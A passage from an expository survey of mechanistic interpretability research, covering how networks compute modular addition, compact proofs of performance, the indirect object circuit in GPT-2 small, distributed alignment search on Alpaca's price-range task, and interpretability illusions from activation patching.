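| 45° and −45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° and −67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 each |
| The other nine | 0 | varies | 0 |

The products add up to 1.765, and multiplying by 2π/16 gives 0.693. With 32 neurons the estimate is 0.673.

Two of the sixteen neurons lower the correct answer's score on this input, but they are among the neurons that raise it most on other inputs. Someone who examined only this input might therefore take them for mistakes.

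We can see why the method works for every input by measuring each phase relative to the inputs a and b, as θ = φ + w(a + b)/2. The activation becomes ReLU[cos θ], and the output weight becomes cos(2θ − D), where D = w(a + b − c). By the angle-difference identity, the weight equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. Neurons at θ and −θ are equally active, so their sine terms cancel. This leaves cos D times 2/3, the area under cos θ cos 2θ between −90 and 90 degrees.

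A different question shifts every θ by the same amount. Different neurons become active, but if the phases are spread evenly, the total barely changes. The total for the correct answer varies between about 0.60 and 0.79 with eight neurons, and between 0.65 and 0.69 with sixteen. If the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, every θ shifts by 180 degrees. Doubling that shift gives a full circle, so the answer stays the same.

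Unlike the carry in the microprocessor's adder, no neuron in this account represents part of the answer. Each neuron is active for about half of all questions and always promotes the same candidate answers. The sum is right because the neurons' phases are spread around the circle.

The real phases are less evenly spaced than in this example. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what we would get by placing points on a circle at random. The phases are still spread around the whole circle, with no part favoured. The neurons also have different weights, which act as the widths of the rectangles. With these weights, the measured error of the approximation is only 3 to 5 percent.

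A later study by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, supports the account. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on p = 23 and found the same single frequencies, doubled phases and even spread. A ReLU's output is x/2 + |x|/2, and when the phases are balanced, the x/2 parts cancel across neurons. The researchers replaced every ReLU in the trained network with |x|, and in another test with x². Accuracy stayed at 100 percent both times. With x or x³, which have no part that survives the cancellation, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, the level of guessing among 23 answers.

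They also analysed what a single neuron contributes when the activation function is x². Its output contains a wave that peaks at the correct answer, plus two unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase. Adding up the neurons strengthens the wanted wave and cancels the others, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. Three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough for exact cancellation at one frequency. Even in the idealised network, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, so for 3 + 5 the answers 6 and 10 also get raised scores, half as large as the boost for 8.

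### Proof length as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much an explanation explains. Suppose we want to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of questions correctly. We can always run it on every question, but that proof is as long as possible and uses no understanding of the network. If we know how the network works, we can cover many questions with one argument. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

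They tested this on 151 small attention-only transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it, and copy what they attend to. The proofs assign worst-case values to the unexplained parts of the network, so every gap in the explanation loosens the bound. The results below are averages over the 151 networks.

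| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs uses the most understanding but guarantees much less than the networks achieve, partly because small errors can add up in a proof even when they don't in the network. If we simplify several matrices and can't show that their errors partly cancel, we have to assume the worst combination. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a bound worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) still recommends compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, and the test doesn't require naming any neuron.

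Yip and colleagues applied it to their MLP layer. The neurons approximate the area under a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2, so the error of each rectangle depends on its width and on where the neuron's phase falls. They could therefore bound the total error from the weights and phases, without running any inputs. The time this takes grows with the number of neurons plus p, rather than with the number of pairs. In the table, an error of 1 would be as large as the average signal.

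| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are useful but loose, at 10 to 16 times the true error, because Yip and colleagues can't yet efficiently calculate how crowded and sparse stretches of the circle compensate for each other. These figures cover only the |x|/2 half of the ReLU. For the whole ReLU, the bound at frequency 12 is larger than the signal. The calculation also leaves out some smaller terms, such as the layer's constants, so it doesn't guarantee that the network answers correctly. The result therefore only partly meets the most demanding of the three grades of completeness, a bound for all inputs, and does so for a single layer.

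They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks, which differed in their starting weights and training pairs. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions each. Of the 100, 78 showed a close match to phase doubling at every key frequency, and 54 passed a rough test for evenly spread phases. The measured errors were below 0.1 in 82 percent of the frequency groups in these 100 networks, and the median bound for those groups was 0.47 on the table's scale. The account therefore applies to more than one network, but a third of the networks don't fit its strict form.

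### The labels that remain

This explanation still contains labels. It treats directions in the network's internal space as the cosine and sine of an angle, groups neurons by frequency and assigns each neuron a phase. We can use the phase to work out which questions activate a neuron and which answers it promotes. These are two of the three senses of a unit's meaning.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) relies more on such labels. It describes each neuron as firing on an approximate coset, roughly a set of evenly spaced numbers, such as every fifth one. The network finds the answer where many of these sets overlap. Similarly, a number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. The paper treats clock and pizza as two versions of this method. *On the geometry and topology of representations*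 (2025) also found that first-layer neurons in several architectures share a common form, in which each neuron approximately adds one wave in a to one wave in b.

The individual labels don't explain how the network computes the answer, though. If we increase every neuron's input phase by 10 degrees and its output phase by 20, each neuron responds to different questions and promotes different answers, but the network as a whole computes almost the same thing. If we squeeze all the phases into a quarter of the circle, we can label each neuron just as accurately as before, but the errors no longer cancel. An explanation has to include how the phases are distributed, but not which neuron has which phase. He et al. found that a neuron's frequency is largely determined by its random starting weights.

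We still need labels for the directions. We could add up the neurons without knowing that the inputs are positions on circles and that the network scores the outputs using cosines, but we wouldn't know what the total meant. The only labels we need are a cosine and a sine for each of a few frequencies.

Describing a neuron only by its main frequency can also omit something important. Yip and colleagues studied a pizza network, yet the clock formula explains 98 percent of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86 percent. They traced the difference to a weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. This second wave adds to the correct answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weak. The neurons can still be explained as a group, but the explanation has to include both waves.

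### Beyond clock arithmetic

Modular addition is unusually symmetric. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer the same, and no number on the dial is special. The integral works because of this symmetry, so nothing similar may happen in less regular tasks.

The most direct extensions are to tasks that keep the symmetry of modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single frequencies, aligned phases and an even spread for generalised modular addition. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine symmetry operations, such as the rotations of an icosahedron. A more complete explanation of those networks gave tighter bounds from more compact proofs, as Gross and colleagues would predict.

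There is also some evidence from large language models, beyond the toy setting. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. All three represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, patching in the full vector for the correct number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, while patching in only a helix fitted with nine functions raised it by 7.21. GPT-J's middle MLP layers use the helices for the two numbers to build a helix for their sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark regard as a form of the clock algorithm.

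This evidence supports interpretable directions, but it doesn't show whether the neurons behind them cancel one another's errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a competing view, from Nikankin and colleagues, that language models do arithmetic with heuristics implemented by specific neurons. If that is right, we would learn more from labels for those neurons than we do from a neuron's phase in the toy network. The helix did worse than a general-purpose fit of the same size on three related tasks, including integer division, so the models may represent numbers in other ways as well.

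Proofs have not scaled as well, because writing one by hand for each network takes a lot of work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained on several layers at once. For a small model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not useful for the whole model. The difficulty is that several features usually act on a neuron together. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the total, and the proof has to allow for the others. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80 percent but also increased reconstruction error by 20 percent.

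In one setting, wide MLPs with random weights, a calculation over whole groups of neurons works without any symmetry in the task. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tracks summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer and needs no labels for neurons or directions. The method relies on the randomness of the weights, much as the toy network relies on the spread of its phases. But it estimates only the average output over random inputs, and its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random weights in very wide networks. Training makes weights far from random, and an average output doesn't explain why a network gave a particular answer.

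## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: a circuit of attention heads

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model does thousands of things with the same weights, so explaining one of them requires first finding the parts involved. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for a small piece of grammar in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt so far to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Researchers still use it to test new methods.

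Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the indirect object's score minus the subject's. It averaged 3.56, which makes the indirect object about 35 times as likely as the subject. The indirect object scored higher in 99.3 percent of sentences.

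A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the 144 heads carry it out:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
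| Induction | 4 | Look back from the second "John" to "went", and also pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Bring this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

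### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, so the effect can reach the answer by many routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time, from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Save all the activations.
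2. Run the original again, but take the sender's output from the copy. Freeze all the other heads at their original outputs, so the change can't travel through them, and save what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original once more, insert only that saved value at the receiver, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started with the final output as the receiver. Patching three heads, called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads give 59 percent of their attention to the indirect object. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's output weights and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching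 two other heads, called negative name movers, raised the logit difference. These heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". A head attends to earlier positions according to how well their keys match the current position's query, and the information it copies from them is called the value. Using path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver, they found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

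The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals were wrong. This gave the following logit differences:

| | Position correct | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
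| Name inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These numbers are close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and a random name gives a name signal of 0. With both signals inverted, the model predicts John over Mary by almost as much as it had predicted Mary over John.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so earlier heads must have moved that information there. By path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, Wang and colleagues found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. They found three more heads, with less distinct attention patterns, by patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the two previous token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate token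 heads reduced the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

### Labels for heads, none for neurons

This explanation assigns a role to each group of heads but doesn't label any of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running as usual, and path patching lets effects pass through them.

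The model's performance on the task still depends on its neurons. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. The circuit therefore explains what the heads do while thousands of unexplained neurons operate normally.

Wang and colleagues labeled almost nothing inside the heads either. They did use the directions that the unembedding assigns to names, because they needed them to check for copying. They labeled variables "repeated name" and "position of its first occurrence", but didn't find the directions that carry those variables. They also didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

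### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name should come next and removes the information about which name. For a set of heads K and a single head v in the circuit, the scores are:

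Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)|

Incompleteness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Minimality: |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The first should be small. The second should be small for every possible K, so that the circuit and the model still agree after the same damage to both. For each head v, the third should be large for at least one K; otherwise v doesn't belong in the circuit.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 percent. The completeness results were worse. Random sets of heads and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The circuit is therefore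 a poor guide to what the model does after some interventions.

Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1) than the full circuit, but did worse on the easier completeness tests. One explanation can therefore predict the model's normal behaviour more accurately than another while being less accurate about its behaviour under intervention.

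### Backup heads and redundant causes

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. The researchers called the eight heads with the largest effect backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. After the removal, one negative name mover even began to raise the correct answer's score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

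A researcher who saw only the 5 percent drop might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this is a general weakness of tests that remove something and see what changes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, then testing one rock at a time would lead us to conclude that neither did. Two neurons in a network could hide each other's effects in the same way if each alone pushes a third neuron close to its maximum.

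Mueller classes backup heads as a different case, called preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. We can discover Billy's role by stopping Suzy's rock, just as Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the name movers. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because nobody knows which combination to remove, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples. Mueller recommends also testing whether switching on a component produces the behaviour, and searching over sets of components.

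It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and that parallel effects usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference. Labels could also help with the search. Four of the backup heads already resembled name movers before the damage, so someone looking for heads that copy names might have found them without removing anything.

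### Other ablations and other prompts

The 87 percent figure also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated every token position instead of sparing the positions the circuit uses. Scores rose when they ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads. The version closest to the original claim, which keeps only the circuit's connections at the positions it uses, had a median score well above 100 percent, so the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

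The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 89 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so we can't rely on it to explain a particular answer.

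They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with other names preserves whatever makes the model produce a name, so this circuit explains only which name the model chooses. Someone who also wants to explain why the model produces a name at all should set activations to zero instead, and may find a different circuit.

The 15 templates don't cover everything either. Because the circuit works by detecting repetition, Wang and colleagues tried repeating both names, by adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. The model then rated John as more likely than Mary 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues had therefore used the head labels to make a correct prediction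 about new sentences, though they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

### Circuits found automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. An early automated method, ACDC, works backwards through the model, ablates each connection in turn and discards those that have little effect on the output. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all these ablations at once, or train a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while preserving the output.

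Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measured how far circuits of various sizes were from matching the full model's logit difference, where 0 is a perfect match. For this task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 or 0.03. Methods that selected whole components instead of connections did much worse, at 0.27 or more. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a later competition on the same benchmark. Methods that average several techniques or drop connections whose effect changes sign between samples scored 0.02 to 0.03, which leaves little room for improvement on this measure. One entry, which rates entire paths from input to output, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on another small model, Qwen-2.5.

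A good score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right mechanism. The benchmark also includes a model trained to solve the task with a known circuit. Here the score measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Patching every connection individually was among the best methods on GPT-2, but it scored 0.28 on this model, while the best method scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual patching may have scored low because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

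Which circuit counts as correct can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier work had counted such connections as part of the true circuit and gave lower scores to three automated methods for missing them. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit as to search for it, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

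None of these methods needs to label anything. They output a ranked list of connections, which can reproduce the model's preference for Mary very closely without showing that the model detects a repeated name. Someone still has to examine what the heads do to find that out.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) provides independent support for some of Wang and colleagues' connections. It checked three of them on 100 prompts, using a different method of assigning credit. When the sentences no longer contained a repeated name, the components that path patching had identified lost far more of their credit than other components did, as expected if they serve this task.

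### Looking inside the heads

Researchers have since tried to find the variables within the heads. Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and name signals in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. They predicted how the logit difference should change when one signal is swapped, and measured the squared error:

| Unit | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
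| Directions fitted to each variable | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The best match using whole heads assigned position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Fitted directions did better, especially for the name, but plain coordinates were almost as good for position. A typical error is still about 1.5 logits, which is large given that the model's average logit difference is 3.56.

*Beyond Components* (2025) reports that most heads in the circuit act strongly along only a few directions, which suggests that a small part of a head performs its role. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) built a dictionary from properties the researchers chose in advance, with one feature for each possible value of the indirect object, the subject and their order. As few as three active features approximated the activations well at every location in the circuit,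 and replacing one feature with another precisely edited the corresponding property. The chosen properties therefore fit the model's internal states.

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without being given such labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested them on the same task in a different model, Pythia-410M. They replaced one name with another, such as Bob with Vanessa, and copied features from the second run into the first until the predictions matched. This took fewer and smaller changes than patching principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). But when they trained more strongly for sparsity, even patching every feature reproduced the second run's predictions less closely. The experiment locates the information more narrowly without requiring anyone to know what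 the features mean.

Work on GPT-2 small's circuit has also examined components smaller than heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) argues that Wang and colleagues mapped the heads without explaining what the underlying computations mean. It splits the heads' weights into smaller components and traces how a previous token head passes its signal to an induction head. Editing the components it identified in a previous token head substantially changed where that head attended.

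Finer units with readable labels can also mislead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a sparse autoencoder to study 300 prompts, 61 of which GPT-2 small got wrong. The feature most closely associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It fired almost exclusively when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7 to 4.4 percent, which is evidence against the explanation the label suggests, that the wrong sense of "keys" was disrupting the circuit. In four of five repetitions with new random prompts, a different feature was most closely associated with failure, although the model always did badly on "the keys".

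They counted an answer as correct only if the model's next word was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. The model could have continued a phrase like "gave the keys to" with "the house" or "the car" instead of a name. If so, it may still have scored Mary above John on the prompts it failed, and the failures would come from whatever determines whether it produces a name at all, which the circuit was not meant to explain.

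## Price comparison in Alpaca: matching a network to an algorithm

Wang and colleagues started from GPT-2's attention heads and worked out an algorithm. Researchers can also start with an algorithm that would solve the task, name its intermediate variables, and search the network for something that behaves like each one. They have to label a few variables but, if the search succeeds, no individual neurons.

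The researchers hope to find a relation called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change inside the network. Matching the network's answers on ordinary inputs isn't enough, because quite different algorithms can give the same answers.

### Swapping a variable in the algorithm and in the network

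The usual way to test for causal abstraction is an interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to the algorithm as well as the network. The test uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm runs on the base, but with one variable set to the value it has on the source. The network also runs on the base, but with the matching part of its activations replaced by what that part contains on the source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree.

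Suppose an algorithm takes three numbers, a, b and c. It computes S = a + b and outputs S + 2c. A small network computes the same function with two neurons:

h1 = S + c

h2 = S − c

output = 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2

| Run | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (S = 3, c = 1) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Source (S = 5, c = 2) | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Base, with (h1 + h2)/2 from the source | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Base, with h1 from the source | 7 | 2 | 9.5 |

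In the algorithm, moving S from the source run into the base run gives 5 + 2 = 7. To do the same in the network, we need a part that holds S. The average of the two neurons, (h1 + h2)/2, always equals S, and half their difference always equals c. We therefore raise the average from 3 to 5 and leave the difference unchanged. The neurons become 6 and 4, and the network outputs 7, which matches the algorithm.

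Copying h1 alone gives 9.5. Swapping only S or only c gives 7, and swapping both gives 9, so no swap of these variables produces 9.5. After the copy, the neurons have the values they would have if S were 4.5 and c were 2.5, which is true of neither run. So neither neuron represents S, but the direction that weights both neurons equally does.

But swapping c instead of S also gives 7 here, so we can't tell from this pair of inputs which of the two variables a direction holds. We can tell with a source where S = 5 and c = 4, because swapping S still gives 7 but swapping c gives 11.

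### Learning where to swap

In the example we could work out the direction from the formulas. For a real network nobody has such formulas, and Geiger and colleagues developed a method in 2023, distributed alignment search, that finds the direction by training:

1. Choose an algorithm and a place in the network, such as the residual stream at one token after layer 10.
2. Rotate the activations there into new coordinates, and reserve some of these coordinates for each variable in the algorithm.
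3. For many pairs of inputs, copy the reserved coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With two neurons, the rotation is a single angle. At 0 degrees, the method swaps h1 and the output is 9.5. The output is 8.25 at 30 degrees and the required 7 at 45 degrees. An angle of −45 degrees also gives 7 because that direction holds c, but training on more pairs would rule it out.

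In the first version of the method, researchers had to decide how many coordinates to reserve for each variable, and trying every possible number is impractical in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that also learns this number. The boundaries between the variables' coordinates start out soft and sharpen during training. This made the search feasible for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

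Researchers name the variables before the search begins, and no step involves looking at what makes a neuron fire. However, they can only test algorithms they have thought of.

### Is the price in the range?

The model was Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave the item's price. All the amounts were below 10 dollars. Wu and colleagues kept the range between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made errors outside those limits and they wanted a reliable behaviour to explain. Within those limits, it answered 85 percent of questions correctly.

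They tested four algorithms. Each algorithm's score is its highest interchange intervention accuracy across the layers and token positions they searched. The last column shows the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Variables to find in the network | Score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
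| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | The two bounds, held as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

All four algorithms answer every question correctly, so we need swaps rather than answers alone to tell them apart. Suppose the base question is whether 1.00 lies between 2.00 and 6.00, and the source question is whether 9.00 lies between 3.00 and 8.00. Both answers are no, but the first price fails only the lower check and the second fails only the upper one. If Alpaca stores the result of each check, copying the lower check from the source into the base should change the answer to yes. If it stores the midpoint instead, the swap replaces 4.00 with 5.50, which is further from 1.00, so the answer stays no. Copying the whole range also leaves the answer at no.

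The two algorithms that check bounds fit the model best. Their scores are as high as the model's accuracy on the task, which is roughly the most one can expect because the model makes errors that the algorithms don't. A score can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The other two algorithms scored only slightly better than a random rotation.

The low scores don't rule out a midpoint somewhere else in the network. Wu and colleagues searched one token position at a time, starting with the first digit of the price. The range comes earlier in the prompt, and Alpaca could store information about its midpoint there. They also acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent, since the network might store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

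The results of the checks appeared most clearly around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last token before the answer. Each variable occupied a subspace of about 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, or 5 to 10 percent, and nobody had to say what any single direction in it stood for.

A rotation of this size contains 16.8 million numbers, so training might find a match that works only on the prompts it used. Wu and colleagues therefore learned rotations on one kind of prompt and tested them on others. They used the lower-bound algorithm for the first row below and the algorithm with both bounds for the rest.

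| Change to the prompt | Alpaca's accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A range of 2.51 to 5.51 instead of 5.49 to 8.49 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text in front of the question | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

With the new answer words, the match got worse only in the last few layers at the final token, where the model is presumably computing which word to output. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca gets wrong, the best score was still 0.71, with a similar pattern across layers and positions. Alpaca may be running the same checks on these questions and making the error in a later step.

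Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. At some tokens the score reached 69 percent, about the same as always giving the more common answer. They also found a subspace where swaps shifted the model's predictions towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These matches arose by chance, and they scored zero on the changed prompts.

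The study explains one step of the computation, for one kind of question. It gives evidence that Alpaca computes two yes-or-no results and combines them, and for most pairs of inputs it predicts the effect of swapping those results. It doesn't explain how earlier layers compare two decimal numbers, or why the model gets 15 percent of the questions wrong.

### A direction the network doesn't normally use

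A successful swap shows that the network responds to a change along some direction. The network may still make no use of that direction on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The third neuron carries the input x to the output. The first also holds x, but the output does not depend on it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0.

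With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we can swap along the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally. The average of these two neurons is 0.5 in the base run and 2.5 in the source run, so the swap adds 2 to each. The three neurons become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for the source input, even though the swap didn't change h3, the neuron that normally determines the output. The swap used a difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, to change h2, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

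They found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to look for the variable that records which of the two names comes first. One search covered the neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues hadn't found to contribute much to the task, and another covered the residual stream just after it. The researchers then measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

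| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part corresponds to h1 in the small example. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the space of possible neuron activity has no effect on anything later. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect where the name mover heads attend.

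Without the disconnected part, the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, while the one in the MLP layer loses most of it. Swapping everything at that point in the residual stream has a similar effect to swapping the direction alone, but swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so it is hard to see how such a direction could show what the trained layer does.

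This also matters for editing models. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again most of the effect depended on parts of the activation that the rest of the model doesn't use. Earlier researchers were puzzled that editing a layer could change a fact the layer didn't seem to store. Makelov and colleagues explain that such an edit can create a new path through the layer, so its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

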